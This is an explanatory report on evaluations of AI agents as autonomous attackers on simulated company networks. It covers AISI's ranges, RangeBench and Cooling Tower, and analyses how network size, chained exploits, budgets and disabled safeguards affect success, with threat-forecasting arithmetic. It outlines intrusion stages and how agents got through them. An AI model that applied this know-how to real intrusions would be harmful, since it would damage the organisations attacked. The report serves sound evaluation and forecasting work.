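# The limits of AI agents in attacks on complex networks and hard-to-exploit software, and what they mean for threat forecasting

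## What is tested when an AI agent attacks a simulated network?

Security researchers test AI systems as attackers by giving a language model a computer, hacking tools and a target, then recording how far it gets without human help. The target may be a puzzle on a single machine, an imitation company network with dozens of computers, or widely used commercial software. Governments, security companies and university groups run these tests to learn how close current models are to carrying out an intrusion on their own, and how long defenders have to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the main testers, has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023.

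### The agent and its budget

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold gives the model a goal, runs each command the model writes, and returns the output for the model to read before it writes the next command. An agent is a language model working in this loop until it finishes or runs out of budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical setup for a long attack, which combines a plain loop with the attack tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. The setup also includes a routine that condenses older history so that the run can continue past the amount of text the model can hold at once.

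Every score measures a model and its scaffold together, and scaffolds differ. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attack tasks, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's. It also used Anthropic's tool to run two models that had no tool of their own.

Every run also has a limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* lists caps on turns, tokens, time or money as the usual ones. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the number one attempt may use, called the token budget, serves as a measure of computing effort. At the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rough scale on which a task that takes a skilled person a minute takes an agent thousands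 of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Human working time is also used to measure a model's ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

### The course of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a standard catalogue of intruders' goals, with 14 headings from reconnaissance to impact. Readers need only a simpler version to follow the tests.

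The attacker first finds the hosts, which are the computers and servers on the network, and works out what software they run. Some of that software has a vulnerability, a flaw the attacker can abuse. An exploit is a working method of abusing that flaw, and a successful one gives the attacker a foothold, meaning control of a first host inside the network. The account this gives the attacker often has few rights, so the attacker tries to raise its privileges, ideally to an administrator's. Passwords or keys on one host may open another, and using them to move between hosts is called lateral movement. The attacker keeps moving until they reach the goal, which might be a customer database or the account that controls every other account.

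A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds or uses it. Many serious intrusions do not need one. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax as its model case. The intruders took over two internet-facing web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one of the servers they found passwords stored in plain text, which they used to get into the database servers and copy sensitive records from 48 databases.

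### Four kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks are the oldest and least realistic form of test. Each is a self-contained security puzzle in which the agent must find and return a string, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable server. A program grades the result by comparing two strings. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's designers, described the shortcomings of these puzzles. They run almost entirely on Linux, while company networks are full of Windows machines. The few machines involved can usually all reach one another, so there is little to explore and there are hardly any false trails. Security monitoring is rare. Solutions to public puzzles also circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them. Ghanem added that puzzle designers leave out patient scouting of a network because it bores human players, although it is probably one of the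 bottlenecks most worth measuring.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several hosts on which people can safely try out attacks or defences. Most ranges for AI agents contain a planted path, a route to the goal that the designers built in on purpose. The range that appears most often in published results is AISI's The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on an imitation company network. To reach the goal, the agent must carry information from one part of the network to another and back out of dead ends. But AISI's ranges don't test the break-in, because the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that agents were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The planted path also helps the agent, because it guarantees that a solution exists.

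Other tests don't guarantee that a successful attack is possible. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a suite called FrontierCyber that gives the model a verifiable goal against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted vulnerability and no predefined route. AISI applied the same idea to a whole network in Zero Energy, which its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed. This is closer to a real attacker's position, but it makes failures harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find. Zero Energy is also still a simulation, with automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it also lacked cloud services, real users and the old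 systems that most organisations accumulate.

The most demanding tests include an active defender, a person or program that watches the network and responds during the attack. Stealth and speed then matter, because the defender may cut off a foothold before the agent has used it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators need such tests because the easier ones are close to saturation, where top models solve nearly everything and scores no longer distinguish them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* partly meets this need with simulated networks that include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who may or may not fall for a deception. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a working organisation. A result against one defender is also weak evidence of how an agent would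 perform against a better or worse one.

### Ways of scoring a run

The strictest score is end-to-end success, meaning the agent reached the final goal. A more forgiving score counts the steps completed along the way. The two scores can give very different impressions of the same runs. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April 2026, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting steps is useful while no model can finish, because it still shows progress. But it is a poor guide to harm, because steps vary in difficulty and an intruder who gets most of the way to a database may not have stolen any data from it.

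*RangeFactory* (2026) reduces the problem by making the steps comparable. Its benchmark contains 1,148 small ranges, each with a chain of three vulnerable hosts and a hidden objective on every host. Each run is scored for one-hop success (reaching the first objective), two-hop success (reaching the first two in order), and end-to-end success (reaching all three).

A company may have many valuable databases, so a test has to define what counts as a successful attack. Singer and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent takes any one critical asset. They separately report what share of all the critical assets the agent captured and how likely any given attempt was to succeed.

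Reported success rates depend just as much on the number of attempts. Some testers report the success rate of a single attempt, others the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds on 30% of single attempts would then have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and about 97% in ten. The formula overstates these chances when attempts fail for the same reason, such as the lack of a necessary tool. *AgentCyberRange* scores by the best of three attempts, while *RangeFactory* gives each model one run per condition, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

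The appropriate score depends on the attacker. A criminal who can easily retry against thousands of companies needs to succeed only once, so the relevant score is the chance of at least one success. The single-attempt success rate is the better measure for an intruder whose first clumsy attempt would alert a security team.

### From test results to threat forecasts

Threat forecasting estimates what attackers will be able to do, when, and what harm they will do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes forecasts in words that correspond to set ranges of probability. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain necessary. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

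Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to forecast in numbers. They divide a type of attack into four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

An agent's score on a range bears most directly on the probability that an attack succeeds. It is much less informative about how many people will use the agent, how often, or against whom, yet doubling any of those factors raises the expected damage as much as doubling the probability of success. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each factor, given a model's scores on two benchmarks. The experts' estimates varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts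 and the damage than for the probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but it still suggests that better attack tests would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

Within the one factor they do inform, failures are hard to read. AISI watched GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, keep pace with a stronger model up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stall. The record of the run could not show whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Those are at least both facts about the model. In other cases the cause lies elsewhere:

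- **The tools.** With one and the same model, Singer and colleagues succeeded in 3 of 40 simulated networks when it typed raw commands and in 37 of 40 when their Incalmo system carried out its plans.
- **The budget.** No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure every time.
- **The environment.** Mythos Preview at first failed a range called Cooling Tower, which AISI built around industrial control equipment. It had got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about industrial targets.

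A deployed model's safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) can also cause failures, and testers often switch them off when measuring capability. Singer and colleagues had to leave some OpenAI models out of their comparison because the public interface blocked attacks.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out what a model can do through tools, prompts and budget. A failure after little elicitation shows only that one combination of model, scaffold and budget did not work on one network. Forecasters also need to know how easily an attacker could change the part that failed. A larger budget takes only money, while a better scaffold may take a few months of engineering. If the model lacks a skill, the attacker may have to wait for the next model, though so far those waits have been short.

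Tests in 2024 and 2025 suggested that agents were weak at attacks across several hosts. In those by Singer and colleagues, agents pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong and lost track of what they were doing as the record of their actions grew. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, found that models were good at choosing the next command but poor at strategy. They drifted from the goal, forgot the network's layout and recovered poorly from dead ends, so long attack chains were an effective barrier. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, still concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed. Irregular had cautioned against treating such limits as stable, and by December 2026 agents had overcome several of them. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in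 April, and a newer version also completed Cooling Tower in AISI tests published in May. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had broken into the hardened network in every completed run.

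## How much do network size and the number of chained exploits reduce success?

A company network usually has far more machines than a security puzzle, and an intruder often has to break into several of them in turn. Both differences should make an attack harder, but it is difficult to measure by how much, because larger test networks also tend to have longer attack routes, different software and different rules. If an agent does worse on a test network with 50 hosts than on one with 10, the extra hosts may not be the cause.

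The best evidence comes from RangeBench, the benchmark that *RangeFactory* introduced in August 2026. Its tests kept the attack route the same and changed only the network around it.

### How RangeBench works

The researchers started with 257 ready-made environments, each running software with a publicly known flaw. An AI agent attacked each one and recorded the access the attack required and the access it gained. The agent succeeded with 239 of them. Other agents then linked the flaws into chains of three, so that compromising one host gave the attacker what they needed to attack the next.

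Many combinations of exploits can't be chained. A flaw that only lets the attacker read files is no use if the next exploit has to run commands. An exploit that works by itself may also fail inside a network whose rules block a connection it needs. The researchers kept 287 chains, all of which an agent with instructions had completed from start to finish.

They then placed each chain in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 machines visible to the agent. This made 1,148 ranges. The three vulnerable hosts were the same in all four versions, and the added machines ran ordinary business services that were not part of the planted path. A larger network therefore gave the agent more places to look but did not lengthen the route to the goal.

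Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Luna each made one attempt per range and condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the tests of size and chain length, the agent received a map of the network, a list of the target services with their known flaws, and any passwords it would need, but it had to produce the exploits itself. Newer models would probably score higher, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages.

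### Larger networks

Every model did worse as the network grew.

| Model | Success, 7 machines | 12 machines | 31 machines | 50 machines | Median tool calls, 7 → 50 machines | Median minutes, 7 → 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 104 → 177 | 33.2 → 56.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 110 → 189 | 34.4 → 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 114 → 198 | 35.7 → 63.7 |
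| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 70 → 106 | 19.0 → 35.0 |

When network size increased sevenfold, each model's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The relative drop was larger for the weaker models because their success rates were lower to begin with. Kimi-K3 lost about one in six of its successes, and GPT-5.6-Luna lost about one in three.

Larger networks probably do reduce success, although 10 points is only a rough estimate of the drop. Success fell at every increase in size for all four models, twelve comparisons in total. *RangeFactory* reports wide error bounds that include zero for every model, and those for Kimi-K3 run from a fall of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4. These bounds come from a deliberately cautious method that assumes the worst possible spread of results. A standard approximation, which treats the runs in the smallest and largest networks as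 unrelated, gives a margin of about 8 points either way and excludes zero for all four models. That margin is probably a little too narrow, because the 287 chains reuse the same 213 flaws.

### Lack of skill or lack of time?

The agents' effort grew much faster than their failure rate. From the smallest networks to the largest, median tool calls rose by 51 to 74% and median time by 71 to 84%. Agents in the larger networks may therefore have failed because they ran out of time.

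In the largest networks, the median run took 60.0 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 63.7 minutes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, despite a one-hour limit. *RangeFactory* explains that the limit covered only the agent's own execution time. The reported times can also include provider delays and test software overhead, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not get extra time to attack. Medians this close to the limit suggest that many runs ran out of time, and some of those might have succeeded with longer. The 200-turn limit probably mattered less, because the agents made roughly three tool calls a minute and, at about one call per turn, would use up the hour before reaching it.

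GPT-5.6-Luna doesn't fit this explanation. Its median run in the largest networks lasted 35 minutes, so at least half of its runs stopped with plenty of time left, but its success rate fell almost as much as the others'. It tended to stop early and explore less when an attack was difficult, so a longer time limit would do little to help it.

The 10-point loss therefore probably has different causes in different models. Repeating the matched attacks with a limit of several hours would show how much of the loss comes from the time limit. Other results suggest that the budget matters a good deal. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI expected scores on its ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

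An agent can also appear to be limited by network size because of how it uses its tools. In *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026) simulated the first stage of an attack, giving the agent ten minutes to find hosts and their open ports (the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections). When a simulated frontier model scanned one host at a time, it found every open port in a 10-host network, 52.2% of them in a 100-host network and 5.4% in a 1,000-host network. When it scanned hosts in batches, it found every open port at all three sizes.

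Even a perfect planner would have failed by running the scans one at a time, because 1,000 separate scans took 1,713 seconds and the agent had only 600. The failure came from how the scaffold issued commands, which an attacker could easily change. However, the simulation covers only discovery, and Örsdemir and colleagues assumed the frontier model's speed and accuracy instead of measuring them.

### Longer chains

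The objectives hidden on the three hosts show how far along the chain each run got. Kimi-K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna reached the first objective in 44.3% of runs and the last in 23.5%. The other two models fell by a similar number of percentage points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 57.8% to 36.2% and GLM-5.2 from 62.8% to 41.2%. Of the runs that reached the first objective, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) never reached the last.

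Requiring two more exploits lowered the success rate by 18 to 22 percentage points, about twice as much as the larger network did. Breaking into the first host was a bigger obstacle than either. Kimi-K3 failed at the first host in 26.2% of runs and at a later one in 18.1%. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the figures were 55.7% and 20.8%.

Long attacks may be harder for reasons other than their length. The later hosts run different software, and their flaws may be harder or easier to exploit. An agent that reaches them also has less time left and a longer record of its own actions to keep track of. *RangeFactory* points out that separating these causes would require runs that start from a standard foothold further along the chain. If agents placed directly in front of the third host did much better than agents that had worked their way there, the length of the attack would be the problem. If they did no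 better, the cause would be the difficulty of the third exploit.

### What the agent knows at the start

The information given to the agent affected success much more than network size or chain length did. When Kimi-K3 received only the entry address and the objective, it completed 15.4% of the attacks. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and adding the target services, their known flaws and the necessary passwords raised it to 55.7%. The weaker models improved by even larger factors. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, rose from 4.5% to 23.5%. *AgentCyberRange* also found that information helped, but the effect was smaller. GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the tasks inside company-like networks, and 46.3% when it had more concrete hints.

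The extra information helped most after the agent had gained a foothold. In RangeBench's collection of 5,541 recorded attacks, Kimi-K3 made all the unguided attempts. With full information, it reached at least one objective in 73.7% of the recorded runs and finished about three-quarters of those. With only the entry address and objective, it reached at least one in 46.3% and finished about a third of those. An agent that has just compromised its first host has to work out which machine to attack next and how it is vulnerable. Long chains may therefore seem difficult partly because it is hard to choose the next target.

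*RangeFactory* reports the effect of size only for agents with full information. An agent with a list of targets can mostly ignore the other machines, while an intruder without one has to examine them, so an uninformed attacker might lose considerably more than 10 points in a larger network. The full information may also have helped more than it would with unknown flaws, because all the vulnerabilities were public and the models may have learned about some of them in training.

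### The arithmetic of chained steps

RangeBench's chains have only three exploits, and many attacks involve more steps. The simplest way to reason about a long attack is to assume that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attack. The probability of completing *n* steps is then:

chance of completing the chain = *p*^*n*

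An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would finish 19% of 32-step attacks. At 98% it would finish 52%, and at 99% it would finish 72%.

The Last Ones has 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first test of the model, and the newer version that AISI reported on in May finished it in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally difficult, a 30% success rate would imply a reliability of 0.30^(1/32), or about 96.3% per step. A 60% success rate would imply about 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the success rate.

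Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the model improved this much. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. But the arithmetic holds whatever the true rates are, and it explains why progress on long attacks can look sudden.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the longest chain that a model can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

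longest chain ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% success rate, this gives about 18 steps at 96.3% reliability and about 43 at 98.4%. That gain would hardly show up in a test of single skills, but it more than doubles the length of attack that the agent can finish half the time. Long attacks are also hard to forecast from short tests, because a small error in measuring *p* becomes a large error in the prediction.

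Sinha and colleagues said the formula is a simplification, and their own experiments contradicted one of its assumptions. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The models had all the knowledge they needed and no planning to do, but their accuracy at each step still fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem with past errors, so it may matter less for current agents.

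The assumption that one failure ends the attack is also too strict in many cases. An agent whose exploit fails can usually try another, as long as it has budget left and nobody has noticed it. This makes a long attack more likely to succeed than the reliability of its individual actions would suggest.

### Why the simple formula fails on RangeBench

RangeBench provides real runs against which to check the formula. Kimi-K3 compromised the first host in 73.8% of its attempts. If the three hosts were equally difficult and success at each were independent, it should have completed 0.738³, or about 40%, of the chains, but it completed 55.7%. The formula underestimated GPT-5.6-Luna by a larger factor, predicting 9% when the model achieved 23.5%.

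Kimi-K3's chance of success went up once it had compromised the first host. It went on to compromise the second host in 87.0% of those runs, and the third in 86.8% of the runs where it had compromised the first two.

A likely reason is that some chains are much easier than others. Suppose Kimi-K3 has a 93% chance of compromising each host in two-thirds of the chains and a 35% chance in the remaining third. It would compromise the first host in about 74% of runs. Most of the failures would be in the difficult chains, so the easy chains would make up 84% of the runs that continued. The agent would then complete all three hosts in about 55% of runs, which is very close to the real result. In this example, the success rate rises after the first host because most runs on difficult chains have already failed, even though the agent doesn't improve during the attack.

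The same problem arises in research on long tasks generally. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. He tested the idea on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In a footnote, he warned that combining easier and harder tasks would make the failure rate seem to decline over time, even if it were constant within every task.

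RangeBench's results have other possible explanations. The first host may be harder than the others, perhaps because some later exploits could use passwords the agent already had. Independent steps with success rates of 74%, 87% and 87% would fit Kimi-K3's results exactly. Some failures could also affect the whole run. A model that refuses to attack, for example, fails at the first host and would have failed at the others too.

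Such explanations are hard to distinguish using success rates alone, as a dispute over METR's data shows. In February 2026, Ord changed his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that agents' failure rates fall as they get further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that the success curves behind this conclusion cannot support it. A curve that seems to show a falling failure rate could also come from tasks in which the rate is constant or rising, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

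Zhao's remedy is to run the same task several times. An agent will tend to succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others if the differences lie between tasks, but its results on the same task will vary if the differences are mostly luck. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, Zhao found evidence against such a fall, though this finding depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

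RangeBench's main results come from one run per range and condition, so they can't firmly establish how much network size and the number of chained exploits reduce success in network attacks. The recorded attacks include a second full-information attempt by Kimi-K3 on most ranges, but *RangeFactory* reports only the combined success rate. Comparing the paired attempts would be an easy way to check how much results vary between runs.

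The answer would help estimate how much an attacker gains by trying again. In the example with easy and difficult chains, a second attempt at every chain would raise the share solved from 55% to about 67%, compared with about 80% if the attempts were independent. Criminals who fail against one company may therefore do better by attacking another than by repeating the same attack.

### Networks with more than 50 hosts

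Other studies give reasons for caution about using the number of hosts to measure difficulty. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026) asked models ten questions about each of six small emulated networks, such as which machines were directly connected. Their best locally run agent answered several kinds of question perfectly on the largest network. It failed to list the subnets (the separate address ranges within a network) on the simplest and most complex networks, but succeeded on three of those in between. The errors depended on the combination of question and network. These were administration questions, and the networks had only about 8 to 15 machines, so the study doesn't show whether attacks get harder on larger networks. It does suggest that two networks of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty.

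Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *No One Architecture Fits All*, compared much larger networks, with 100 and 1,010 hosts, in a simulation where agents choose from a fixed set of actions and face an automated defender. The results went in different directions:

- Foundation-Sec, a language model specialised in security, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts on the smaller network and 55.0% on the larger one, a difference small enough to be chance.
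- An agent built from OpenAI's gpt-oss models fell from 33.5% to 19.5%.
- Agents trained by trial and error in the simulation, without a language model, fell from 81.0% at best to zero.

These results can't be attributed to network size, because other conditions changed too. In the larger network, the attacker could not move between subnets, and attempts lasted 150 steps instead of 100. The defender had also trained separately for each network. Success meant disrupting a single host, which doesn't require crossing a large network. The collapse to zero also had little to do with navigating a thousand machines. The trained agents reliably compromised a host but then failed to gain administrator rights on it, a step that required no movement through the network.

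Tests with working software have stayed much smaller. The networks that Singer and colleagues built had 22 to 50 hosts. *AgentCyberRange* has 156 internal hosts, but they are spread over eight ranges, or about 20 each. *AEGIS* (2026) tested two agents on a single realistic exercise network with 11 servers, 30 user computers and 5 network appliances, so it cannot show how network size affects success. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated attack tools, concluded that tests with several hosts are still too small and simple to support claims about large company networks.

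None of these studies measures complete attacks on working networks of more than about 50 hosts while changing only the size, though many companies have hundreds or thousands of machines. Researchers have also tested agents on large live networks, but nobody can hold everything else fixed there. Below 50 hosts, the controlled evidence covers only RangeBench's conditions: Linux machines, a linear chain of three exploits, and none of the Windows account systems that many companies rely on.

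Predictions for networks larger than those tested in RangeBench depend heavily on how its trend is extended. If each additional machine lowers Kimi-K3's success rate by the same number of percentage points, the rate would reach zero at about 250 machines. If each doubling of the number of machines lowers it by the same number of points, Kimi-K3 would still succeed about a third of the time on a network of 1,000 machines. The results at the four measured sizes fit the doubling assumption slightly better, but they are too uncertain to rule out the per-machine one.

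## How far do agents get in long attacks on small, weakly defended networks?

The Last Ones has about 20 hosts, fewer than RangeBench's larger networks, but its route to the goal is much longer. AISI has run it on models released since August 2024. The earliest model completed about two of the 32 steps on average, but by July 2026 the best models were finishing the whole attack in most attempts.

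### The two ranges

The network in The Last Ones has four subnets. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without credentials and has to reach a protected database. AISI marks nine milestones along the way, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

AISI has raised its estimate of how long the attack would take a human expert. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* puts it at 14 hours. AISI's April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview gives 20 hours for the same 32 steps without explaining the change, and later posts repeat the higher figure. A claim that a model can do "20 hours of expert work" is therefore quite uncertain, since the same work would count as 14 hours under the earlier estimate.

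The steps also differ a lot in length. Under the 14-hour estimate, an expert takes about 6 hours for the first 22 steps, or roughly 16 minutes per step on average, and about 8 hours for the last ten, or roughly 48 minutes per step. An agent that completes the first 22 steps has done 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in human time.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps. The agent has to get through ordinary office computers to reach an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Cooling Tower has fewer steps than The Last Ones, but it was harder for the first models that could finish The Last Ones. AISI chose where one step ends and the next begins, so step counts from different ranges are not comparable.

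### The record from 2024 to 2026

The table shows the published results for The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The fourth column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

| Date | Model | Complete attacks | True success rate (95% interval) | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to February 2026 | Seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 | None | – | 16 for Opus 4.6; 22 in the best single run |
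| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 22 |
| April–May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | 3–56%, or 7–65% | About 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | – |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | None | – | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | 17 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | 44–97% | – |

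The models before April 2026 improved steadily, but none finished the attack. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, which came out eighteen months later. With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 reached 16 steps, halfway through the attack.

Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI tested two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its development. AISI reported on the newer one in May. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also received the newer version, so the older score understates the capability of the model they were using.

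GPT-5.5 also has two scores, but AISI doesn't describe a second version of the model. The Decoder's report on AISI's first evaluation gives 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts, while AISI's post in May gives 3 in 10 and doesn't mention the earlier figure. AISI may have repeated some attempts or scored one differently. The later figure is better to quote, but the choice hardly matters because both scores are consistent with almost the same range of true success rates.

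Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was soon due to release for anyone to download, then finished the range in one of ten attempts. AISI tested it jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) noted that four publicly released closed models had already finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2.

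An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the highest score in the table. The score comes from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing. The onyxdigital blog post *It was in the system card* quotes AISI's judgement from the card that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had access to them. AISI considered Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, about equally capable of this.

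Scores on The Last Ones are now too high to distinguish the leading models well. AISI has since built harder ranges, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported in December.

### Where failed attempts stopped

The average number of steps combines attempts that finished with attempts that stopped early. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 steps in total. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of those, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 and never finished. By the same calculation, Kimi K3's nine failed attempts averaged about 15 steps.

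These figures suggest that the main obstacle is somewhere in the middle of the route and that agents that get past it have a good chance of finishing. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 fits this pattern. If the pattern is real, the steps hardest for agents are not the ones that take people longest, because the last ten steps account for more than half of the human time. But an average of 18 could also come from some attempts stopping at step 11 and others at step 27. Knowing the last step reached in each attempt would settle the question.

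It is harder to say which skill the models lacked, but it probably wasn't advanced exploit writing. UK AISI / CAISI also gave Kimi K3 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The hardest goal was to make the engine run any code the attacker chose. The most capable models achieved this in about 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, so that range can't require exploit writing at that level. AISI's description of its ranges supports this conclusion, since it says they contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software.

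Coordinating a long attack seems the more likely problem. Irregular tested GLM-5.2 separately in July. According to onyxdigital's summary, the model's main weakness was sustaining a long chain of dependent steps, more than carrying out the individual techniques. The model's stall on The Last Ones fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Token limits explain only some of the failures. The first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that the newer version's average number of completed steps levelled off before the limit, at a high number but short of all 32. More tokens alone would therefore probably not have made many of its failed attempts succeed. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off much lower, apparently because it lacked the necessary ability.

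### The misreading of Cooling Tower

For more than a year of model releases, results on Cooling Tower seemed to show that agents were bad at attacking industrial equipment. In AISI's first study, which tested seven models, the most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the range's seven steps, and no model completed more than three. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both finished The Last Ones but could not finish Cooling Tower.

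One explanation was that models have much more knowledge of ordinary computers than of industrial ones. The blog monkfrom.earth explained GPT-5.5's failure this way, calling industrial protocols "unfamiliar territory" for the model. This is plausible, since industrial machines communicate in specialised ways that most software never uses.

Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers, and The Decoder reported the same of GPT-5.5, so neither attempt tested how the model would handle the industrial equipment behind them. It is a mistake to infer from the name of the final target that the industrial equipment caused the failures.

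The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If models had lacked knowledge of industrial protocols, Cooling Tower might have remained unsolved until a developer trained a model on them. If the obstacle was ordinary network intrusion, models could overcome it through any general improvement in that skill. In May, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so at least one model could handle both the network intrusion and the industrial protocols.

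Even after this success, the difficulty of the industrial part remains uncertain, because the seven failed attempts may have ended in the office network, at the industrial controls, or some in each. The 30% success rate for the whole range is therefore only a lower bound on the rate for the industrial part. If the agent reached the controls in only half its attempts, for example, it succeeded in 60% of those. AISI could measure the industrial part directly by starting some attempts with the office network already under the agent's control.

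### What ten attempts can establish

Most of the scores for complete attacks are based on ten attempts, so the intervals in the table are wide. For a score of 3 in 10, the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65%. An agent with a true success rate of 6.7% would finish three or more of ten attempts about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

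At the lower limit of 7%, an attacker would need about 15 attempts on average for one success, while at the upper limit of 65%, one or two would usually be enough.

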